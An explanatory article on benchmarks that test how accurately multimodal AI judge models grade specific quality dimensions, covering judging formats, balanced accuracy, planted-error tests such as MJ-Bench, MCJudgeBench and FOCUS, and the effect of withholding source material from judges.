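# Benchmarks for how well multimodal AI judge models assess specific dimensions of quality

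## What judge models do and how a single dimension is tested

A judge model is an AI model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. It receives text, an image, a video clip or a recording of speech, along with the request that produced it and grading instructions. It returns a score or a verdict, usually with a short justification. A multimodal judge accepts images, video or sound as well as text. Most judges are general-purpose models given a grading prompt, though some research groups train models specifically for grading.

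Developers use judges mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. According to *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025), judges can replace human raters in steering a model's training towards what people prefer and, after training, in picking the best of several answers to the same request or filtering out poor or unsafe ones. A judge's mistakes then affect whatever depends on its ratings.

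Benchmark scores are the most visible case. Google DeepMind launched the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, or MKA, on 10 November 2026. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents it as a test of how AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools, reason across visually complex tasks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, describes how it runs the benchmark in *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026). The benchmark has 200 tasks from 10 industries. The agent gets files such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and has to turn them into a finished report, slide deck, spreadsheet or marked-up image. A slide deck can't be graded with a simple answer key, so experts wrote about 70 weighted criteria for each task. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at its medium reasoning setting,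 examines the submitted files and decides which criteria they meet, giving roughly 14,000 verdicts for every model on the leaderboard.

Small errors in those verdicts can matter because the leading models' scores are close. *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026) reports overall scores of 73.26% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 71.89% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a gap that Google's own researchers treat as noise. (Google's leaderboard shows 57% and 54% because its headline score counts only the harder criteria.) Factual accuracy makes up 75% of the overall score and visual design 25%. If the judge missed a certain kind of flaw in tidy charts, and so wrongly passed an extra 6% of the design checks for a model that makes them, that model would gain 1.5 points overall, more than the gap between first and second place. The ranking would stay the same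 if the judge were equally lenient with every model, but mistakes that depend on the kind of output can change it, because models produce different kinds.

In training, the judge's score becomes the reward, the number the model is trained to increase. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained copies of one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, on feedback from different judges, then asked people to rank the resulting images from 1 (best) to 6. Under one training method, the copy trained on GPT-4o's feedback had an average rank of 2.28, and the copy trained on Claude 3 Opus's feedback had 5.17. Under a second method, the gap was much smaller, 2.20 against 3.00. The results therefore depended on the training method as well as the judge, but changing only the judge could move a copy from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

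### Three judging formats

In single scoring, the judge receives one output and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 5, or a verdict such as pass or fail. MKA works this way. The format takes little compute and needs nothing to compare the output with, but without a comparison the judge has to rely on its own standard for what separates a 3 from a 4.

Pairwise comparison removes that difficulty because the judge receives two outputs for the same request and says which is better, or that they tie. In reference-guided scoring, the judge scores one output by comparing it with a known good output. This gives the judge a fixed point of comparison, but Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Isn't Believing* that good references are hard to find for many open-ended tasks. For example, many different pictures could correctly answer a request for a harbour at dusk.

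Benchmarks in use often mix judging formats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects. Pass-or-fail checks on a single submission cover the verifiable parts of each task. A pass is harder to define for depth of analysis and presentation, so the judge compares two submissions on these and may call a tie. The firm draws its judges from panels of three models from different companies, to reduce bias towards submissions from a judge's own model family. MKA uses a single judge, from a company whose models are on the leaderboard.

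In pairwise comparison, a judge's choice can depend on the order of the two items. For MJ-Bench, Chen and colleagues showed judges pairs of generated images in which one followed the instruction better, then swapped their order. InternVL-Chat 1.5, an open model, picked the better image 75.8% of the time when it came first and 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite bias, picking the better image 31.1% of the time when it came first and 73.0% when it came second. If the experimenter had used only one order, that arbitrary choice could have made either model look competent or poor. Careful benchmarks therefore run every pair in both orders.

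The format also determines what a benchmark can measure. Ko and colleagues follow common practice in evaluating pairwise comparisons by the share of pairs on which judge and human agree, and single scores by the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, but not whether they match. A judge that scored every output exactly one point too high would have a perfect correlation of 1 and would still pass outputs that ought to fail.

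### What an overall score can hide

Take a request for a picture of a red car outside a café in low evening sun, with a cup on the table by the door and a sign reading "COFFEE". One generator returns a sharp, handsome image in which everything is right except that the car is blue. Another gets every requested detail right, but the shadows are a little odd, the lettering is slightly uneven and the whole picture is soft. A careful grader might score the two images like this, out of 5:

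| Dimension | Image with the blue car | Softer image |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 5 |
| Spatial accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Physical plausibility | 5 | 4 |
| Lettering | 5 | 4 |
| Finish | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The averages are identical, so they don't help someone who needs a red car or wants to train an image generator to get colours right. Each row of the table is a dimension (or criterion), meaning one named aspect of quality. Testing a judge on one dimension means checking whether its verdict on that row is correct, regardless of the other rows.

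Real judges rarely compute an average like this. They are asked to rate the image in general and return one number, and nobody can tell how much colour counted towards it. Khan and colleagues measured how often judges scoring this way miss a fault altogether. They edited one error into each of a set of good images (a red car became a blue one, a cup moved from the top of a table to underneath it, a shadow pointed towards the light) and had four models score the images before and after. The models, all current in April 2026, were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. When a judge gave one overall score without further guidance, the score did not change for 46% to 55% of the faulty images, depending on the judge. When it scored separate aspects of the image, the relevant scores did not change for 33% to 47%. Asking about each aspect by name therefore seems to help, although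 part of this gain disappears once harmless edits are taken into account.

### Where the correct answers come from

To test a judge on a dimension, researchers need samples whose correct verdict they already know. A positive sample is an output that meets the criterion, and a negative sample is one that fails it. The correct verdict can come from people or from how the sample was made.

To produce human labels, raters score each dimension of real outputs separately. These outputs contain the errors that models really make, in their natural proportions, which is hard to get any other way. But people disagree, especially about dimensions such as tone or style. A rater who finds an image beautiful may also be generous about its spatial accuracy, which makes the labels for different dimensions less separate than they look. There may also be few raters. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues,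 2024), an early benchmark of multimodal judges, relied on six of its own authors, who worked independently and were told not to let the length of an answer sway them.

The alternative is perturbation, which means changing an output in a known way. If someone turns the red car in a correct image blue, we know the new image has the wrong colour without asking raters. MJ-Bench uses several edits of this kind. To make negative samples for image quality, Chen and colleagues masked a hand, face or limb in a good picture and had a model repaint it badly. They also blurred pictures to imitate an out-of-focus or moving camera. For sexual content they did the reverse, starting with unsuitable images as the negative samples and having a model paint harmless objects over the offending parts to make the positive ones.

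How well a perturbation isolates its dimension depends on how it is made. Painting over one region leaves the rest of the image unchanged. For violent and shocking content, though, MJ-Bench used GPT-3.5 to remove the one or two most toxic words from a prompt, then generated a new image from each version. Two separately generated images can differ in composition, lighting and much else, so a judge might choose the right one for a reason unrelated to safety. Edits can also leave traces, so a judge could pass an anatomy test by reacting to the smudged edge of a repainted hand, without checking the anatomy.

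Perturbation also needs people, because automatic edits can go wrong. Khan and colleagues had human reviewers compare every edited output with the original and sort the edits into those that introduced a subtle but real error, those that were too obvious or made no sense, and those that should not lower the score. Checking whether an edit turned a car blue is still much easier for a reviewer than rating the quality of the colour out of five.

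### Two demands on a judge

Harmless edits are as useful as planted errors for testing a judge. A planted error makes the output worse on one dimension, so the judge should lower its score. A harmless edit, such as paraphrasing a correct answer or altering a part of the image that the request never mentioned, should not change the verdict. A test needs both because a judge that marks down any change would catch every planted error, and one that always returns the same score would never penalize a harmless edit.

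A judge's detection rate is not very informative on its own, because the judge may also react to harmless edits. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a generated image one overall score, the score changed for about 54% of the planted errors and about 45% of the harmless edits. When it scored separate aspects, those figures rose to 67% and 57%. The gap between them, which reflects the effect of the error itself, grew only from about 8 points to about 10. So most of the apparent gain from naming the dimensions came from a greater tendency for any score to change. This is partly built into the measure, since a change in any relevant aspect counts as a reaction. The comparison is rough because the harmless edits were not designed to match the harmful ones.

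A blind spot is a type of error that a judge model systematically misses. If a judge overlooks wrong shadows only now and then, its judgments are noisy, and asking it several times may help. Repetition will not help a judge that nearly always overlooks them, and only a test built around shadows will reveal the problem.

### Why the mix of good and bad samples matters

Some judges give high scores almost regardless of what they are grading. MLLM-as-a-Judge (Chen et al.) found that Gemini's first vision model gave scores of around 4 out of 5 most of the time and seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, did much the same. Such a judge can look excellent on a test set in which most samples are good.

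When most samples in a test set are good, plain accuracy can rank a judge that accepts everything above one that can tell good samples from bad. Suppose a test set has 90 good samples and 10 bad ones. A judge that accepts everything is right about the 90 good samples, so its accuracy is 90%. A more discriminating judge accepts 80% of the good samples (72 of them) and rejects 70% of the bad ones (7 of them), so its accuracy is only 79%.

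Balanced accuracy corrects for this. It is the mean of two rates, the share of good samples that the judge accepts and the share of bad samples that it rejects:

balanced accuracy = (share of good accepted + share of bad rejected) / 2

| | Accepts everything | Discriminating judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good samples accepted | 90 of 90 (100%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Bad samples rejected | 0 of 10 (0%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
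| Plain accuracy | 90% | 79% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |

The order of the two judges is now reversed. Any judge that ignores the sample gets 50%, whether it accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, because whatever it gains on one rate it loses on the other. Plain accuracy gives the same result on a balanced set, with equal numbers of positive and negative samples. On an unbalanced set, the judge that accepts everything scores higher on plain accuracy than the other judge once good samples make up more than about 78% of the set. Modern generators usually get most things right, so a random collection of their outputs could easily pass that mark on many dimensions.

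Balanced accuracy alone does not show whether a judge is fit for use. In the example, the discriminating judge rejects 25 samples, 18 of which are good. If a company used it to filter outputs with the same mix of good and bad, nearly three quarters of the rejected outputs would be good. The measure can also give a harsh judge and a lenient one the same score. A judge that rejects every bad sample and half the good ones scores 75%, as does one that accepts every good sample and half the bad ones. Some later benchmarks therefore report a judge's ability to tell good from bad separately from its leniency.

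Pairwise tests avoid the problem of the mix of good and bad outputs, since each pair contains one better and one worse output. A judge that always picks the first output scores 50% if the set includes both orders of each pair. Ties cause a similar problem, because the score depends on how they are counted. On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, GPT-4o scored 35.3% when ties counted as wrong and 100% when Chen and colleagues excluded them. It called a tie on nearly two thirds of the pairs and judged the rest correctly. Whether so many ties make it a poor judge or a cautious one depends on how its verdicts will be used.

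### The first multimodal benchmarks

Researchers began to test multimodal judges systematically in 2024, after similar work on judges of text. Early tests measured whether a judge agreed with people overall. For MLLM-as-a-Judge (MLLM means multimodal large language model), Chen and colleagues collected 4,414 pairs of an image and an instruction from 14 existing datasets, covering captions, charts, mathematics and more. Six models wrote about 17,000 answers. Eleven models then judged the text of answers, not the images, by scoring answers individually, comparing them in pairs and ranking whole batches. The team compared these judgments with its own human annotations. GPT-4V, the strongest judge, agreed with people on 77% of pairs, excluding ties, but its individual scores correlated at only 0.49 with human scores, and Gemini's at 0.30.

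Those numbers have not been stable. When Ko and colleagues used the same benchmark in May 2025, they listed another team's newer measurement for GPT-4V, a correlation of 0.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more capable model than anything available in early 2024, reached only 0.39. It may have applied stricter standards than the original annotators, or it may have been worse at a particular task, such as checking charts for errors, but a single agreement score can't show which.

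MJ-Bench, from July 2024, tests judges of generated images and partly separates the dimensions of quality. It covers four broad perspectives: whether the image matches the instruction, safety, image quality and demographic bias. It divides the first into objects, attributes such as colour, actions, spatial relations and counts. Even between the broad perspectives, a single judge's results varied widely, which an average would hide. Claude 3 Opus chose the better image in 57% of the pairs that tested the match with the instruction but in only 12% of those that tested image quality, with ties counted as wrong.

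*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) lists several later benchmarks, including VL-RewardBench, which concentrates on cases that are hard even for the best models; Multimodal RewardBench, which adds expert knowledge and safety; and Judge Anything, which extends to video and audio. Khan and colleagues' use of planted errors comes instead from work on judges of plain text, in particular a 2024 checklist study by Doddapaneni and colleagues.

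## Text answers checked one requirement at a time

Researchers developed the planted-error method on plain text, where they can change one word or number and leave the rest of an answer alone. The checklist study that Khan and colleagues drew on, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024), tested judges that newer models have long since replaced, so the numbers below are historical.

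### Planted errors in written answers

The study covers long-form writing, factual accuracy, instruction following and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts, then wrote copies of its answers with errors added, using separate instructions for each of 22 kinds of error. In a factual answer, 1987 might become 1887. In a reasoning answer, the formula for the area of a circle might change from πr² to 2πr. Other errors included misspelled words, events in the wrong order and ignored formatting instructions. Graduate students compared the copies with the originals and decided which changes deserved a lower score. The final set has 1,884 errors and 516 harmless changes, including paraphrases that keep every fact.

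What counts as a miss depends on the judging format. In single scoring, the judge misses an error if it does not lower the score. In pairwise comparison, it misses the error if it fails to choose the original. In reference-guided scoring, the judge sees the original as the reference and misses the error if it gives the damaged copy full marks. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest judge in the two formats without a reference. These are its results in four of the set-ups:

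| Set-up | Long-form errors missed | Factual errors missed | Instruction errors missed | Reasoning errors missed | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Single score on a named dimension, with grading guide | 86% | 76% | 77% | 37% | 97% |
| Pairwise on a named dimension, with rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| Reference-guided score | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

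Doddapaneni and colleagues found that the judges missed over half of the planted errors on average. GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better in the first row, missing 48% overall.

The reference-guided results look much better, but the test was easier. The reference was the original answer that GPT-4-Turbo had used to make the damaged copy, so a judge could find the error by comparing the two. Any score below full marks also counted as a detection, which favours harsh judges. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, missed only 1% to 5% of the errors this way, but it gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless variants.

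In the second row, naming a dimension and adding a grading guide made the judge miss more errors, whereas Khan and colleagues found that judges of images missed fewer when the prompt named each aspect. The last column explains most of this difference. On factual answers, GPT-4-Turbo changed its score for 46% of planted errors in the first set-up and 24% in the second, but the rate for harmless changes also fell, from 29% to 3%. The gap between the two rates grew slightly, from 17 points to 21, while on long-form answers it shrank from 14 points to 11. The extra guidance mainly made the score less likely to change at all, and had little effect on how well the judge told errors from harmless changes. This comparison is rough because the harmless changes were not matched to each ability. The guided judge also had only three score levels to choose from, though widening the scale to five helped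 only a little.

Average scores for an ability hide large differences between kinds of error. In the first set-up, GPT-4-Turbo missed 10% of the errors that made a long answer incoherent but 80% of the misspellings. Among the instruction errors, it missed 38% of the answers that did more than the prompt asked and 85% of those that rested on a wrong assumption about the prompt. When given the named dimension and grading guide, it missed all 71 answers with events or steps in the wrong order.

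Sometimes a judge correctly described the error in its explanation but did not lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues used another model to find such cases in the explanations. Counting them as detections improved the results only slightly, so most misses were not just failures to lower the score for an error the judge had described.

### A label for every requirement

A falling score doesn't show whether the judge reacted to the right thing. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, May 2026) removes this ambiguity by having the judge label each requirement in an instruction as met, partly met or unmet. It has 141 instructions containing 653 requirements, which the paper calls constraints. The instructions come from two older benchmarks of how well models follow complex instructions.

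A small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers. Lee and colleagues chose a weak model because a stronger one would satisfy nearly every requirement, leaving few failures for the judges to find. The failures are the model's own, unlike the planted errors of 2024. Human annotators labelled 555 requirements as met (85%), 65 as unmet (10%) and 33 as partly met (5%). On a tenth of the instructions, three annotators worked independently and agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

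One of the easier instructions asks for two grammatical sentences that avoid the letter "e". The model answered: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The judge has to decide on three requirements:

| Requirement | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two sentences | Met | There are two |
| No letter "e" | Unmet | "near", "lone" and "tree" contain it |
| Correct grammar and real words | Met | Both sentences are sound |

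A judge that reads the answer for general quality will probably like it, and if the judge marks all three requirements as met, it still gets two of the three labels right. A more careful judge might call the second requirement partly met because the first sentence complies, but the annotators labeled it unmet.

Lee and colleagues measure correctness in two ways. The first is plain accuracy, the number of correct labels divided by the number of requirements. The second, macro-F1, gives the three labels equal weight. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the requirements with that label that the judge finds. The two combine into an F1 score, and macro-F1 is the mean of the three F1 scores:

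F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

macro-F1 = (F1 for met + F1 for partly met + F1 for unmet) / 3

A judge that labeled every requirement "met" would be right on 555 of 653, an accuracy of 85.0%. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.31, because its F1 would be 0.92 for "met" and zero for the other two labels. The table compares this hypothetical judge with the seven real ones, which have their reasoning mode switched on where Lee and colleagues tested it. The last three columns show how often labels changed when they should have stayed the same.

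| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Changed in five repeats | Changed with the grading prompt's layout | Changed with the answer's wording or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.598 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 85.3% | 0.529 | 24.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.603 | 14.1% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 0.569 | 14.8% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
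| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 0.637 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.9% | 0.616 | 14.7% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.0% | 0.441 | 35.4% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Calls everything met | 85.0% | 0.31 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, is less than a percentage point more accurate than an imaginary judge that calls every requirement met, a difference of about five requirements out of 653. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is less accurate than the imaginary judge but has the highest macro-F1 of all. This is again the effect of an unbalanced test set, in which met requirements outnumber the rest by almost six to one. A judge that wrongly marks down 10% of the met requirements has to label 56 of the other 98 correctly to match the imaginary judge's accuracy.

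Lee and colleagues examined the results of representative judges label by label. The judges were good at recognizing met requirements, weaker on unmet ones and weakest by far on partly met ones. Most judges labeled partly met requirements as met more often than they labeled them correctly, so anyone using such a judge to find near misses would miss many of them. There were only 33 partly met requirements, so a single verdict changes the recall for that label by three points, and small differences in macro-F1 are not enough to show which judge is better.

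To measure consistency, Lee and colleagues first ran each judge five times on the same material with random sampling on, and counted a requirement as inconsistent if any of the five labels differed. They then minimized the randomness and made harmless changes. Three changed the grading prompt's layout, for example by listing the requirements in a different order. Others paraphrased the answer or rearranged its sentences. GPT-5 mini proposed 282 such edits to the answers, and the annotators kept the 201 that left every correct label unchanged.

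The repeat column is not directly comparable with the two columns beside it, because five runs give a label more chances to change than one comparison does. For GPT-5.2, two randomly chosen runs disagreed on 7.4% of requirements, almost the same as the 7.3% for edited answers. Consistency also doesn't indicate correctness, as the last row of the table shows. With reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 2.9% of its labels across the five repeats. Reasoning raised its macro-F1 from 0.585 to 0.603 and its rate of changed labels to 14.1%. When a harmless change altered whether a label was right, it corrected a mistake about as often as it introduced one.

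Some label changes are reasonable. One edit to the pond answer replaces "glows" with "shimmers", which contains an "e". The answer failed the requirement before the edit and still fails it, so the benchmark treats the edit as harmless. But a judge that had given partial credit for a first sentence with no "e" would now have a good reason to withdraw it, and the benchmark would count that as an inconsistency.

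### Errors that change direction with the criterion

A judge can grant about as many passes as human raters do and still be too lenient on one criterion and too harsh on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a clear case from September 2026 in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The judge was Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, used in its yes-or-no mode. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, so these results do not describe a general-purpose language model. Jev judged 72 replies from 12 conversations on two criteria, and three dialogue researchers had rated the same replies.

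| Criterion | Passed by raters | Passed by Jev | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 49 (68.1%) | 65 (90.3%) | 17 | 1 |
| Uses knowledge | 42 (58.3%) | 27 (37.5%) | 1 | 16 |
| Both | 91 of 144 | 92 of 144 | 18 | 17 |

Jev gave one more pass than the raters did across the two criteria combined, so its overall pass rate does not show a problem. But on "understandable" alone, it failed only 6 of the 23 replies that the raters had failed.

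The problem probably comes partly from the criteria. The criterion for "understandable" allowed off-topic or badly formed replies to pass, but the raters seem to have failed replies that contradicted themselves. Three general-purpose judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) had similar trouble. These judges and Jev each recognized between 17% and 35% of the failed replies.

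A reply meets the "Uses knowledge" criterion if it makes good use of a fact supplied with the conversation. Three of the 12 conversations came with no fact. The raters passed all 18 replies in those three, but Jev failed 16 of them, and these were the only replies it wrongly failed on this criterion. Its harshness here therefore comes from only three conversations and reflects a disagreement about how to mark a requirement that does not apply. It is weak evidence about whether Jev can recognize a well-used fact.

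Results on a third criterion, "engaging", are stronger evidence that raters follow conventions missing from the written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same wording and three-level scale for two collections of dialogue. On average, Jev and the three general-purpose judges scored replies 0.7 to 1.0 levels below the raters on one collection, but differed from them by at most 0.3 levels on the other. The raters of the first collection may have compared each reply with others in the collection, which the judges could not do. Rao and Callison-Burch proposed this explanation after looking at the errors and have not tested it by rewriting the criteria.

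A second judge may not help much with such errors. On criteria with several levels, 96% of the general-purpose judges' verdicts on Jev's most confident mistakes gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

### Missing evidence and missing ability

A judge may also fail because it hasn't been given the source material the answer should agree with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all of the company Hosho, tested this in October 2026 by giving the same judge the same answers with and without that material.

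In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. Three times, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

The judge could not have found this error from the reply alone, because the same reply would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost. When an answer is acceptable given one source but not another, the judge needs an input that differs between the two cases. Otherwise it has to treat them alike, and a fixed verdict will be wrong in one of them. In information theory, this limit is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing cannot recover information that the input lacks. A judge may recognize a false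 claim from general knowledge without seeing the source, but it cannot determine from that knowledge what a particular set of passages contained.

For the pond answer, by contrast, the instruction and the answer contain everything the judge needs. A judge that overlooks the "e" in "tree" therefore lacks ability, and a better one could catch it. To find out whether a failure comes from the evidence or the judge, an experimenter can change one while keeping the other fixed, then do the reverse.

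Kumar and colleagues used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, with and without the document. Balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Supplying the document raised the score by about 0.2, while changing the judge moved it by about 0.02, although the most expensive judge costs at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The errors that remain when judges have the document are the ones attributable to their ability or to doubtful labels. Three judges are too few to show that 0.587 is a ceiling for judging without the source.

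The judge does not need the whole source. In another experiment, giving it only the 11% most relevant to the claims preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. That result is less certain, because a small model had to decide whether each of the judge's complaints matched an error that annotators had marked, and results can depend heavily on the matching rule. Under this rule, giving the judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule based on quoted words, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because a judge that quotes much of an answer gets credit even when its complaint is wrong. The LLM-AggreFact scores avoid this problem because they compare verdicts directly with human labels.

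A good reference answer cannot always replace the source. On news summaries, a judge given a correct reference summary had a balanced accuracy of 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it achieved with neither reference nor article. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a difference from the reference is poor evidence of an error. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. The 2024 checklist study was an even more favourable case for using a reference, because the damaged answer was identical to the reference apart from the error.

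Missing evidence does further harm when a model revises its work on the judge's advice. Kumar and colleagues had two open models revise their answers to instructions whose requirements a program could check. The original answers met 84% of the requirements, but after feedback from a judge that had not seen the instruction, they met only 70%. They met 87% when the models were told to revise without any feedback, and 90% when the models were given an exact list of the failed requirements. Feedback did nearly as much damage in a less extreme case, where the judge saw the user's request but not the specific requirements.

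## Planted errors in image descriptions and generated images

Planting a single error is harder in a picture than in a paragraph, because an AI image editor may redraw much of the picture to alter one object. In April 2026, Khan and colleagues applied the planted-error method to images in a benchmark called FOCUS. One half tests judges of written answers about an image, and the other half tests judges of images generated from a written prompt.

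### From a good output to a damaged copy

Khan and colleagues hand-picked 600 questions with images and 750 image prompts from 14 existing benchmarks, including MJ-Bench. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image generated images from the prompts. People then reviewed the outputs. Small flaws in these originals did not matter much, because the test is only whether a damaged copy is rated worse than its original.

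In one text item, the question is which fruits in a picture are in baskets and which lie loose on the table. The good answer lists three strawberries and a half-eaten apple among the loose fruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the picture, the question, the answer and an instruction to replace something with a similar but wrong thing. It returned a copy of the answer with raspberries in place of the strawberries, along with a short description of the change. The altered sentence reads just as well, so a judge can catch the error only by looking at the picture.

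Image items need one more step. One prompt asks for a heavy black bowling ball in the middle of a trampoline, with the fabric stretching deeply under its weight. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the good image as input and wrote an instruction to make the fabric flat and taut and remove the wrinkles around the ball. Gemini 3 Pro Image then made the edit. The damaged image shows a heavy ball resting on a surface that doesn't bend.

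Human annotators, some of them the paper's authors, then labelled each change. Both of these changes are valid errors. If the editor had recoloured the trampoline's frame, whose colour the prompt doesn't specify, the right label would have been "score-invariant", the paper's term for a harmless change. Obvious or nonsensical changes are labelled invalid. The annotators could see the changed words highlighted or the two images side by side, with a description of the intended error. This made real changes easy to confirm, but it also meant the annotators knew what they were supposed to find. Khan and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed.

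The final set has 3,097 planted errors and 992 harmless changes. There are 39 kinds of error, and harmless changes seem to make up the fortieth of the paper's 40 "perturbation dimensions". The errors fall into eight categories:

| Output | Category | Planted errors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Visual grounding | 500 | Strawberries become raspberries |
| Text | Semantic interpretation | 178 | An account of a dog's accident in a kitchen loses the dog's motives |
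| Text | Visual reasoning | 388 | A target on a billboard drops from 25% to 20%, and the later sums follow suit |
| Text | Long-form generation | 187 | A wistful poem about a ruined Ferris wheel turns cheerful |
| Image | Visual fidelity | 510 | A matte vase becomes glossy |
| Image | Scene coherence | 525 | A digital multimeter appears in a Victorian laboratory |
| Image | Physical plausibility | 477 | A bowling ball leaves a trampoline flat |
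| Image | Text rendering | 332 | "Breathe" becomes "Braethe" |

The names of the narrower kinds of error make them sound more distinct than they are. One example of "disorganized composition" moves a chef's hat from a dinosaur's head to the table, which is an error of position. One example of a "literalized idiom" gives a ball's shadow a pointed tip because the prompt describes the shadow as sharp, but "sharp" is hardly an idiom here. The broad categories also overlap. The trampoline prompt states that the fabric stretches, so a judge could find the error by checking the picture against the prompt, without understanding weight.

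Some of the valid errors also may not deserve a lower score. One question is about the position of an orange tabby cat. The good answer puts the cat behind a stack of thick hardcover books, and the damaged answer puts "the animal" behind "a stack of items", which is vaguer but still true. A judge that gives both answers the same score may not have missed anything, because its standard for detail may just be lower than the annotators'.

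### What counts as a miss

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, each at its highest reasoning setting. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. FOCUS defines a miss much as the 2024 checklist study did. In single scoring, a judge misses an error only if its score stays the same. This is slightly generous, because raising the score for the damaged copy also counts as a reaction. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the original alone. Answering that both outputs are equally good or that both are unacceptable counts as a miss. In reference-guided scoring, the judge misses an error if it gives the damaged copy full marks.

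For harmless changes, Khan and colleagues report the share that did not affect the score or verdict. A perfect judge would miss 0% of the planted errors and be unaffected by 100% of the harmless changes. If the two percentages are equal, the judge reacts to harmless changes as often as to errors, so its reactions can't be used to tell the two apart.

Each format except reference-guided scoring has four prompts. The plain prompt tells the judge to give one overall verdict, and the second adds a general grading guide. The third tells the judge to give separate verdicts on several broad aspects, which the paper calls axes, and the fourth adds a grading guide for each axis.

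For images, judges rate prompt adherence, text-image alignment, image quality, accuracy, completeness, safety and bias, plus overall quality. FOCUS sorts its planted errors into narrower categories, such as colour, spelling and physics, but judges are never asked about these by name. The benchmark therefore tests whether a narrow fault affects a broad rating. A judge that fails might still answer correctly if asked directly whether, for example, the trampoline should sag.

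### Planted errors and harmless changes together

Each cell in the next two tables gives the percentage of planted errors missed, then the percentage of harmless changes that left the judge unaffected. The first figure should be low and the second high. These are the results for generated images:

| Judge | Single, plain | Single, named axes | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, named axes | Reference-guided |
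|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.2 / 54.7 | 33.0 / 43.3 | 31.5 / 27.1 | 17.7 / 14.2 | 21.7 / 30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.6 / 62.7 | 34.0 / 43.0 | 31.8 / 28.8 | 24.4 / 11.7 | 30.0 / 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 51.2 | 36.1 / 35.1 | 23.6 / 11.4 | 27.9 / 35.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 54.8 / 68.3 | 46.5 / 60.2 | 32.8 / 20.3 | 25.9 / 19.0 | 27.8 / 33.0 |

And these are for written answers about images:

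| Judge | Single, plain | Single, named axes | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, named axes | Reference-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3 / 43.4 | 27.8 / 36.0 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 11.6 / 12.7 | 15.1 / 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1 / 47.8 | 28.2 / 28.4 | 15.7 / 18.3 | 15.7 / 22.2 | 18.7 / 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6 / 43.1 | 24.6 / 26.3 | 22.8 / 12.8 | 14.5 / 12.3 | 19.9 / 22.7 |
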